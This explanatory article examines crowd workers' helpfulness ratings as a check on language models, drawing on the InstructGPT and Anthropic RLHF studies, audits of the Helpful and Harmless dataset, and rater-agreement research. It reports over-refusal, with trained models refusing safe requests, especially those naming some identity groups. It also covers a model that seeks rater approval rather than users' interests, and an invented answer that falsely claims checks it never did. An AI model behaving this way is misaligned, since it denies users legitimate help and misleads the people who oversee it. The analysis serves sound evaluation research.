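# Crowd workers' helpfulness ratings as a check on language models, and their weaknesses

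## What a helpfulness rating is, and what an audit asks of it

A helpfulness rating is a person's judgment of how well a language model (a program that writes text in reply to text) answered a request. The person either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer on a scale. Developers often hire crowd workers to do this. These workers are paid per task or per hour, usually through an online platform, and need not be experts in the subject of the answer.

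Developers use helpfulness ratings to train models and also cite them as evidence that a model is good. When cited as evidence, a rating is an audit signal, which is a measurement used to check a claim about a model. It is also a proxy, because it measures approval in place of what the auditor wants to know, such as whether the answers are good, whether the model will hurt someone, or whether it is trying to do what its users want. A high rating is much better evidence for some of these than for others.

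### Helpful, honest and harmless

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which proposed calling an assistant aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and redirects a request that rests on a misunderstanding. An honest assistant gives accurate information with well-judged confidence (when it claims to be 80% sure, it should be right 80% of the time) and is open about what it knows and can do. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

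An invented example shows how helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness differ. Someone asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles, and the model tells them in three short steps to mix bleach and vinegar, spray the tiles and wait, then scrub and rinse. It adds that it has checked the method against both product labels. The answer is a good attempt at the task because it is short and clear, and the tiles will probably come clean. It is also dishonest, because the model checked no labels, and dangerous, because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas. These faults are independent, since the mixture would still be dangerous without the claim about the labels, and the claim would still be false if the model had suggested water instead of vinegar. A model that only declined to advise on cleaning products would be harmless and honest enough, but unhelpful.

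In an appendix, Askell and colleagues give a second, much stronger account of helpfulness, in which the assistant always tries to do what is in people's best interests. The mould answer fails that test, and the three criteria begin to merge. If harm is never in your interest, and withholding a benefit counts as harm, then helpfulness and harmlessness are one criterion, which also includes honesty because people value it. The researchers keep three names for practical reasons. The criteria also merge only when one person's interests are considered, since helping a man who wants a bomb harms his neighbours. When reading a rating, people can easily confuse the weak sense of "helpful" with the strong one. A rater looking at a screen can usually recognise a good attempt at the task, but that is far from knowing that the model serves its users' interests.

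### How a rating comes about

The requests can come from users or from the crowd workers themselves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had typed into the company's web interface for trying out models. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowd workers make up their own requests in live chat. Workers who read a customer's prompt have to guess what the customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may guess wrong. Workers who write their own requests know what they want, but the requests people make up when paid to do so may be a poor sample of what users ask.

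The next choice is the annotator pool, the group the raters come from. It might consist of crowd workers, domain experts or volunteers. The developer may screen them with a test, or just read some of their work and keep those who seem good at it.

Instructions to raters vary widely. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide what "helpful" meant, while OpenAI's team told raters which quality to prioritize when two conflicted. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, a 2026 paper for which 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports, takes a middle course. Its guidelines list good and bad signs for each dimension of quality but set no weights, because the researchers wanted to capture how people trade off the dimensions on their own.

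Whether raters check facts depends partly on what the developer asks for and partly on how much time they have. Bai and colleagues did not expect much checking, and they report that workers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work. The report-comparison guidelines recommend 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the researchers flag any pair rated in under three minutes. In 15 minutes, a rater comparing two research reports can look up a few claims but probably can't go through the references.

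In the interface that Askell and colleagues describe, a person chats with the model, sees two answers at a time, and picks one, usually after being asked to choose the more helpful and honest answer. Some interfaces also offer a tie. The report-comparison guidelines do not allow ties. At least three annotators judge every pair, and the majority decides. Each annotator also writes one to three sentences explaining the choice, which the researchers keep for auditing and quality control but do not use in training.

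### Choices, scales and attributes

In a pairwise comparison, a rater chooses between two answers. This is the easiest format for raters because they only have to notice which answer is better, without keeping a fixed standard in mind. However, the result is only relative, so a rater who has to choose between two dangerous answers will still mark one as better.

On a Likert scale, which has fixed steps, the rater scores each answer by itself. OpenAI's raters, for instance, also scored overall quality from 1 to 7. From these scores an auditor can tell which of two answers is better and whether both are poor. But raters use the scale differently, so one may give a 5 where another gives a 6, and nobody can be sure that a rater's 5 means the same on Friday as it did on Monday.

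In a third format, the rater scores several attributes separately. The HelpSteer datasets, which collect human judgments of model answers, do this for attributes including helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The mould answer could then get a high mark for coherence and a low one for correctness, a difference that a single overall choice would hide. But the rater would still need to know the chemistry, and the scores cover only the attributes the designers thought to include.

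Combining comparisons with written reasons gives some idea of what raters have in mind when they choose. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators compared answers and explained their choices, and the researchers then had a language model check the explanations for 24 factors outside the HelpSteer attributes, such as politeness and empathy. Of the explanations, 90.1% mentioned factors that the researchers class as adjacent to those attributes, 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, meaning roughly that the answer echoed the prompt. The researchers take this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance worked. They may be right, but annotators wrote their explanations after choosing and had been told to focus on substance, and a rater swayed by a warm tone may not know it or may prefer not to write it down.

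About 49% of the reasons annotators gave for their choices in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contained a word that the researchers associate with correctness ("accurate", "missing", "wrong" and so on), and only 16.5% contained one associated with helpfulness. Part of the gap arises because the list of correctness words is much longer. Still, choosing the better answer seems to be largely a judgment about whether it is right, which is what a non-expert without time to check is worst placed to judge. The format also matters, because these annotators had to keep to one or two sentences. Annotators for the earlier dataset had no such limit, wrote more than twice as much, and mentioned every attribute more often.

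### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of a set of pairwise comparisons is the win rate, the share that a model wins. Win rates become awkward with many models, because not every pair meets equally often and a model that faces weak opponents wins more. Analysts therefore usually fit a Bradley–Terry score, one number θ per model, chosen so that differences between the numbers predict the win rates. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support conversations, uses the standard form:

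$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

The analyst finds the values of θ that make the observed votes most likely. To convert these to the more familiar Elo scale from chess, she multiplies each by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adds 1500.

If model A wins 60% of its comparisons with model B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 174 puts A about 70 Elo points above B. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The 1500 is arbitrary, and *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) points out that only differences between scores are meaningful. The scale has no threshold above which an answer is good enough.

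How to count ties is an easily missed decision that affects the final number. That paper follows a common convention and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 40 go to A, 20 go to B and 40 are ties. With ties split in half, A has 60% and leads by 70 Elo points. If the analyst drops the ties instead, A has 40 wins out of 60 and leads by 120.

The formula also assumes that rating gaps add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the gaps total about 141 points, and A should beat C 69% of the time. Raters' choices may not fit this pattern. If they prefer C to A, no set of three ratings can represent their preferences. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) relays the criticism that real comparisons often break this rule. The same paper distinguishes the original Elo system from a Bradley–Terry fit. The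 original system updates a rating after each contest, so the order of the contests affects the result, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit weighs all votes equally whatever their order. Many published "Elo scores" for language models are Bradley–Terry fits on the Elo scale.

An auditor who has only the final score can't see the voters' reasons, if anyone collected them, or how good the responses were. Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 17.0% were for "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties, so voters named no winner in more than a third of comparisons. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses votes from Arena, a platform that collects people's preferences between pairs of models, and leaves out the "both bad" votes when fitting the scores. Its data also lack the voters' identities, and one person may have voted many times, so nobody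 can tell from the scores whose preferences they reflect.

The most important omission for safety is severity. The ordinary fit gives every vote the same weight, so a loss for a slightly dull answer counts the same as a loss for an answer that would have exposed someone to poisonous gas. *HEART* weights votes by how strongly the rater preferred the winner, on a scale of 1 to 5, which helps a bit. But strength of preference is the rater's own impression, and a rater who misses the danger will not prefer the safe answer strongly, or at all.

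### Ratings for training and ratings for an audit

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a preference model to the ratings, which predicts which answer raters would choose, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Raters may do exactly the same task whether their ratings are used to train a model or to test one. Askell and colleagues used one interface both to collect training data and to test models against each other.

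The faults that matter in training data differ from those that matter in an audit, though. Bai and colleagues included a comparison in their datasets only if the worker expressed a preference stronger than the weakest available. This makes sense for training, because a model learns little from a near-tie. In an audit, near-ties are part of the result. If raters can hardly tell two models apart in nine comparisons out of ten, the models are close, whatever the result of the tenth.

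Random error is tolerable in both uses if there are enough votes, but shared bias is a more serious problem. Suppose raters reward a confident tone, and developers train a model on their choices. If similar raters with similar instructions then grade the result, the model will score well partly for its tone, and the auditor will have confirmed only that the training worked. She needs raters, prompts or criteria that are at least partly independent of the training signal. Ouyang and colleagues changed the criteria: their raters put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers really cared about. This is good practice, but it means that preference figures from the two stages measure different things.

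### Safety, intent alignment and the auditor's chain

Safety here means that what a model says or does causes no serious harm to users or others. A rater can spot an insult or a threat, but whether an answer will do harm often depends on what somebody does with it later. OpenAI's team first asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether the text contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. Raters can answer these, but the answers are a proxy for potential harm, which is itself a proxy for actual harm.

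Intent alignment, by contrast, is a claim about a system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview for the podcast AXRP. By this definition, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned if it was trying to get what the person wanted. Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, that it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to an AI system, and that "what H wants" is even more problematic.

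Whether or not the definition is imprecise, it implies that ratings can be wrong about alignment in both directions. A rater would give the aligned assistant a low rating for the apples. She would give a high rating to a misaligned model that gives her exactly the answers she likes because its only aim is her approval.

An auditor who uses ratings to support a claim about quality, safety or intent relies on four assumptions. The first is that the rater can see what matters. In the mould answer, she can see the dangerous recipe, but she can't tell from the text whether the model looked at any labels. She must also judge what she sees correctly, which in this case requires knowing about chlorine. Third, she must resemble the users closely enough for her judgment to stand in for theirs. Someone who has cleaned with bleach for years may not notice that an answer lacks a warning a first-time tenant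 badly needs. Finally, the cases she sees must be typical of the cases users bring.

That chain may hold well enough for a claim about average quality, and an auditor can test parts of it. A safety claim must also cover rare cases. If a model gives a seriously dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 will contain no such answer about nine times in ten. When the sample does contain one, the model loses only a single vote, even if the rater recognises the danger. For intent alignment, the problem is at the start of the chain, because raters can't see a model's motives in any case, typical or rare. An auditor might infer a motive from how the model behaves across many situations, including some where the answer that pleases the rater differs from the one that serves the user. But she would have to build those situations on purpose and know for herself which answer served the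 user.

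## How two laboratories collected ratings, and what the ratings showed

In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a long paper on training an assistant on people's choices between answers. Both laboratories reported which models raters preferred and ran other tests on the same models, so readers can check the ratings against the other results. The two papers contain much of the best case for ratings, and some of the clearest evidence that a helpfulness rating is a bad way to judge safety.

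### OpenAI's contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3, its earlier language model. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of text from the web, which is different from following instructions. OpenAI had contractors write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then had them rank sets of answers, and used the rankings to train the model further through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

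OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. To screen candidates, it had them flag sensitive text, rank answers, and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the replies, but made the final choice by judgment. This favoured candidates who already agreed with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe InstructGPT as aligned to the preferences of its labellers and researchers, not to human values in general.

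In the final evaluation, truthfulness and harmlessness took priority over helpfulness, and the contractors got a written rule for conflicts. They were to choose the more helpful answer only if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. A win under this rule is better evidence than a win on helpfulness alone, because the rater has at least tried to mark down falsehood and harm.

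The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers had agreed 73% of the time. These rates are respectable for such varied requests, although the screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so nobody knows whether a second person would have chosen differently on those.

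### What the contractors preferred

In the most famous result, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a model's size.) When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when the researchers put examples of good behaviour in GPT-3's prompt.

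The preference for InstructGPT was not limited to the people who had trained it, at least among contractors from the same two suppliers. The second group of contractors preferred it at about the same rate, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. The researchers also divided their labellers into five groups, fitted a preference model to four of them, and tested it on the fifth. The preference model predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups it had learned from.

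The ratings also showed something that standard tests missed. OpenAI trained two more versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, large public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that such collections favour tasks that a computer can mark easily. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. One sample prompt in the paper is a request for a story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Such a story has no answer key, so asking people which one they prefer is a reasonable way to find out which model writes better stories.

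### The other tests of InstructGPT

The results of the truthfulness tests mostly matched the ratings. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the input, such as summaries, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. The contractors also marked these fabrications, so this test isn't fully independent of the ratings. But the drop is probably real, because the contractors were answering a much narrower question than "which is better?" and had the source text in front of them.

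Results were weaker on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit false answers. According to the first version of the paper, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, but the version in the NeurIPS conference proceedings has only "more often". The first version's results section reports small but significant improvements, except that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Contractors preferred this small model's answers to those of the much larger GPT-3, so their preference was not evidence that training had made it more truthful.

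When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that had become better at following instructions. The least toxic model in the same experiment was one trained only to imitate the contractors' written answers. Raters ranked it last, possibly because its outputs were very short or broken. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and by the researchers' measure its bias rose when they told it to be respectful.

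The contractors also answered OpenAI's narrower questions about harm, but Ouyang and colleagues report that outputs such as violent content and harmful advice were too rare to show statistically significant differences between models. The study could therefore establish a large difference in everyday quality but almost nothing about dangerous answers. The researchers also write that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually do what the user asks, even when this could cause real-world harm.

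### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic's process was much looser. Bai and colleagues recruited workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only those with the site's "master" qualification. They later added people from Upwork. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of these workers' conversations and kept the people whose chats were sophisticated and varied.

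The researchers did not filter workers by the quality of their choices, and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They suspected that people who write well and steer the model into interesting discussions also judge answers well. They also hoped that a large, diverse set of judgments would be as good value for money as a smaller, carefully checked one.

When Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. People choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The researchers call their result poor compared with OpenAI's, but the two aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's figures measure agreement among labellers. The researchers also suspected that their examples were unusually hard.

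The researchers had also tried having workers review one another's conversations, and found that workers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. Filtering by agreement might therefore have removed some of the best workers. That is a fair defence of not filtering, but the original hunch, that good writers would be good judges, remained untested.

The workers' choices were noisy but contained a usable signal. The researchers had written a separate set of comparisons to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A preference model trained on the workers' choices picked the better answer in 86% of these comparisons. Another laboratory had reported that people averaged 75% on the same set. A preference model learns from tens of thousands of choices, so much of the random error in them cancels out.

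The preference model's most confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst case, the question was how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search the web, and the other was a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors. The preference model strongly favoured the fluent one. Bai and colleagues note that a person had written both answers, whereas the preference model had learned only from model-written text, which may be why it did so badly.

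But people also have trouble spotting fluent errors. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", one of Anthropic's assistants gave a plausible etymology with mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They concluded that human feedback doesn't properly penalize errors this subtle.

Anthropic also had crowd workers compare its models with professional writers. The workers preferred its main assistant, trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless, to the writers 56% of the time, and an assistant trained only to be helpful 51% of the time. In Anthropic's ordinary helpfulness comparisons, however, the helpful-only model did better. The researchers attributed the inconsistency to the prompts, which the writers had made up and were often "softball questions". If they were right, changing the prompts was enough to reverse the ranking of the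 two models.

Comparisons may also get less reliable as answers get better, because choosing between two good answers is harder than spotting a bad one. Anthropic's final preference model predicted workers' choices 74% of the time for answers from its first models, 70% for answers that an early preference model had selected, and 67% for answers from its latest assistants.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

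Anthropic collected ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness in separate conversations. For harmlessness, workers tried to make a model misbehave, a practice called red-teaming, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery or provoking the model into abusive language. At each turn they chose the more harmful reply, and the researchers counted the other reply as the better one for training.

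Bai and colleagues then trained preference models on mixtures of the two datasets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind.

If helpfulness had nothing to do with harmlessness, a preference model trained only on helpfulness would get about half the harmlessness comparisons right by luck. To do much worse than that, it has to pick the wrong answer systematically. In the bank robbery example, a workable plan is a better attempt at the task than a refusal, so a preference model that rewards good attempts favours the plan. A high helpfulness score on a harmful request is therefore evidence that the answer is unsafe.

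Anthropic trained some models only to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. Raters preferred the helpful-only models when asked just about helpfulness, but those models were also far easier to provoke into harmful responses. An auditor relying on helpfulness ratings alone would have chosen the more dangerous assistant. This could happen even if every rater answered correctly, and more raters or more careful ones would have made the auditor more confident in the wrong choice.

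It is less clear how much of this conflict is unavoidable. Preference models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and this was easier for larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the smallest preference model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness and the largest only 1.5%. It seems that a large enough model can learn to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and judge the responses to each accordingly.

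Anthropic's researchers say their method of collecting data also made matters worse. Red-teamers always chose the more harmful reply, so the data had many examples of what not to say but few good responses to harmful requests. Some early assistants recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers had hoped the assistant would act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. They recommended that others have workers choose the best reply instead.

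### What later audits found

Anthropic released its comparisons as the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which other researchers have used to train more than 200 models. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 conversations, a random tenth of the harmlessness half, and judged whether the reply marked as better was acceptable in its own right. Without disputing the workers' ideas of harm, they counted a reply as acceptable if the model declined the request for safety reasons or explained helpfully what was wrong with it.

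Only 11.8% of the preferred replies passed the audit. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. A model could therefore score well on comparisons like these by being incompetent or by being slightly less harmful than the alternative. The auditors did all the annotation themselves and read each conversation once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it seems unlikely that they are wrong by enough to make the data reliable.

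The red-teamers' requests varied just as much. Some were about bestiality or violent crime, while others were about what someone might write with alphabet soup, or whether time flows only forward. The data doesn't record severity, so all of these count equally.

To see what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older language models, which they chose because the models had not had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpfulness half alone and another on the whole dataset. They then measured how often each version refused requests from XSTest, which contains both unsafe requests and safe ones that look dangerous.

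| Base model | Safe requests refused (helpfulness data only) | Safe requests refused (all data) | Unsafe requests refused (helpfulness data only) | Unsafe requests refused (all data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The models trained only on helpfulness data refused almost nothing, which fits Anthropic's experience with its own helpful-only assistants. Harmlessness data made models refuse more unsafe requests, but they also refused between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. In some of these apparent refusals, the models probably hadn't understood the question. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models had learned to apologize when they didn't understand.

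Refusals also varied by the group mentioned. The researchers put different identity terms into the same set of prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 version refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness half of the data, and "young" and "old" in the helpfulness half, so a model may learn to treat mentions of some groups as a warning sign. When the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, refusals fell for nearly all of the terms. The problem comes from which requests the workers happened to write, so an auditor who checked their choices one by one would miss it.

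The auditors also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's work. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the auditors complain that the literature treats it as an inevitable consequence of safety when much of it comes from poor data and crude objectives. They have a good case when a model refuses an innocent question because it contains the word "Muslim", since safety doesn't require that refusal. But in the bank robbery example, helpfulness and harmlessness do conflict, as the auditors accept, and better data won't change that.

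They did not read the helpfulness half of the dataset as closely, but *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined how well a preference model had learned the whole dataset. The study scored all 160,800 pairs with an open-source preference model from before and after its developers trained it on Anthropic's data. Before that training, the model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred in 57% of pairs, and afterwards in 74%. In the other 26% it still gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected, including 8% of pairs that it had got right before.

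These failures might come from a weak preference model or from bad labels. Revel and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 Turbo, a much more capable model from OpenAI, judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the crowd workers on 86% of the pairs that the preference model had got right both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had got wrong both times. The researchers conclude that the failures come partly from ambiguous and noisy entries in the data. That is plausible, given how often Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the workers. But the two language models could also have biases in common that people don't share, and only new human ratings of the disputed pairs could rule that out.

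### Separate labels for the same answer

One way to address the conflict is to ask raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from a group at Peking University, has both judgments for each pair of answers. Anthropic had two datasets, but its workers judged any given pair on only one of the two qualities. The Peking University data also has labels for whether each answer is safe by itself, what kind of harm it involves and how severe the harm is.

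This solves part of the problem. If one answer contains a plan for the robbery and the other a refusal, the plan can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness, and an auditor can see both results. She can also tell a safe answer from the less harmful of two harmful ones, which Anthropic's comparisons did not allow. And if a developer's new model is more helpful but less harmless than the old one, the developer can no longer conceal or overlook the loss by combining both ratings into one average.

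Someone still has to decide how much helpfulness is worth how much risk. OpenAI made that decision in its instructions, so the contractors applied it each time they chose. With separate labels, the developer can set the trade-off afterwards and change it without collecting new ratings. This makes the decision easier to inspect, but the ratings do not determine the right trade-off.

Asking the rater a second question, about harm, also doesn't give her any new knowledge. If she misses the danger in the mould recipe, she will mark it as both helpful and harmless, and an auditor may well treat each label as confirming the other.

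## How often raters disagree, and about what

When two raters prefer different answers, one may have missed a mistake, or they may want different things. An auditor should respond differently to these two cases, but the votes look the same in both. Better-informed raters will make fewer mistakes but will still have different tastes and values, so somebody has to decide whose preferences count.

### Measuring agreement

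The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters make the same choice. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. Suppose two raters each choose answer A half the time and agree on 73% of items. By chance, they would both choose A on a quarter of items and both choose B on another quarter, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.23/0.5, or 0.46. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If raters split their choices evenly, the agreement of about 73% among OpenAI's training contractors gives a kappa of about 0.45, and the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers gives 0.26.

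Correcting for chance agreement matters a lot for safety labels, because most answers are safe. Two raters who each call 95% of answers safe would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, so an agreement rate of 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. At that rate, when one rater flags an answer as unsafe, the other also flags it only one time in five.

For ratings on a scale with several steps, analysts often measure agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Krippendorff's alpha works similarly and handles any number of raters. A kappa from one study is only roughly comparable to an alpha from another.

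Published agreement values for language-model ratings tend to be modest. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset of conversations by professional scriptwriters whom Upwork hired. Language models generated candidates for the next line at each turn, and five annotators judged each one. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items.

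The annotators judged whether the model's line matched the writer's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation, not how helpful it was. They agreed most on the control items, which were random lines and rephrasings of the writer's own, where the answer was obvious. In pilot studies, annotators had struggled to pick the more reasonable of two reasonable lines, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. Anthropic's researchers had suspected a similar difficulty when their comparisons became harder to predict as the answers improved.

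### Experts and crowd workers

If crowd workers disagree because they lack knowledge, experts might resolve the disagreement. Researchers can test this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, in which two crowd workers and two screened domain experts judged every pair of answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who plans to release the code once a venue accepts the paper, so its results need checking.

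The two experts rating each item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Two raters who disagree have no majority, so Jha focused on the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed among themselves. The two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha also found that on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, the benchmark's authors and the experts they had recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

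Experts split half the time, so some of the reversals probably have nothing to do with expertise, and 9.2% shouldn't be read as the crowd workers' error rate. MultiPref has only two experts per item, so nobody can check how often another two experts would have reversed the first pair.

The figure also depends on how an analyst treats split votes. If every split counts as a tie, the groups pick opposite winners on 2.5% of items. These are the same 265 or so items as before, now as a share of the whole dataset instead of the unanimous part. If a single vote for answer A is enough for A to win a split, the figure rises to 29.8%.

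Despite these disagreements, the six models ranked in the same order on both datasets whichever group's labels Jha used. This can happen because a model that loses one comparison when the experts vote may gain another, leaving its win rate almost unchanged. On MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points.

Jha argues that the rankings matched by luck, which larger leaderboards won't have. Two neighbouring models swap places if the switch changes the difference between their win rates by enough to reverse it. That change has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. If ten models were spread evenly over the range that the six occupied, neighbours would be 2.2 points apart, and each of the nine neighbouring pairs would have about a 20% chance of swapping. The chance that none of them swaps is about 0.8 to the ninth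 power, or 13%. Jha's more exact calculation gives an 86% chance that at least one model moves, and with twenty models this is nearly certain.

The check on this calculation is weaker than Jha suggests. For six evenly spaced models, the formula gives a 28% chance of a swap, and resampling the real data also gives 28%. But the real models aren't evenly spaced, and one pair is only 0.8 points apart. Jha puts that pair's chance of swapping at 38%, already higher than 28%. With all the real gaps, the formula gives about 61%. The 86% is therefore a rough estimate. The general point still holds because more models in the same range means smaller gaps, and many public leaderboards rank far more than ten.

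The ranking doesn't matter for some purposes. An auditor looking for dangerous answers needs the label on each item to be right, so reversals don't cancel out. When a developer claims that a language model used as a judge "agrees with humans" 80% of the time, the figure depends partly on which humans the developer hired. Jha tested three such judges and found that they agreed with the crowd workers' majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority (2.2 to 4.3 points in the analysis Jha had chosen in advance).

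Experts don't supply a single standard either. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had a language model predict the scores that nine experts each gave to business proposals. With one method, telling the model an expert's stated criteria made its predictions worse for seven of the nine. The method may be partly at fault, but the experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, and people's accounts of how they judge can differ from how they do it.

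### Mistakes, tastes and values

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out what raters disagree about. They counted a pair of answers as divisive if raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divisive. Quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

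The researchers sorted the disagreements by cause. One disagreement could have several causes, so the figures below overlap.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

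Many of these disagreements have no correct resolution. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got a 356-word list of considerations from one model and 53 words from another. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model described itself in character, and in the other it imitated the server's command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request, and training would not help a rater know which one this user wanted.

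Some raters also disagreed about whether the model should help at all. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one model listed some and the other objected to the idea. Raters who choose different responses may know the same facts about pets and still disagree about what is right.

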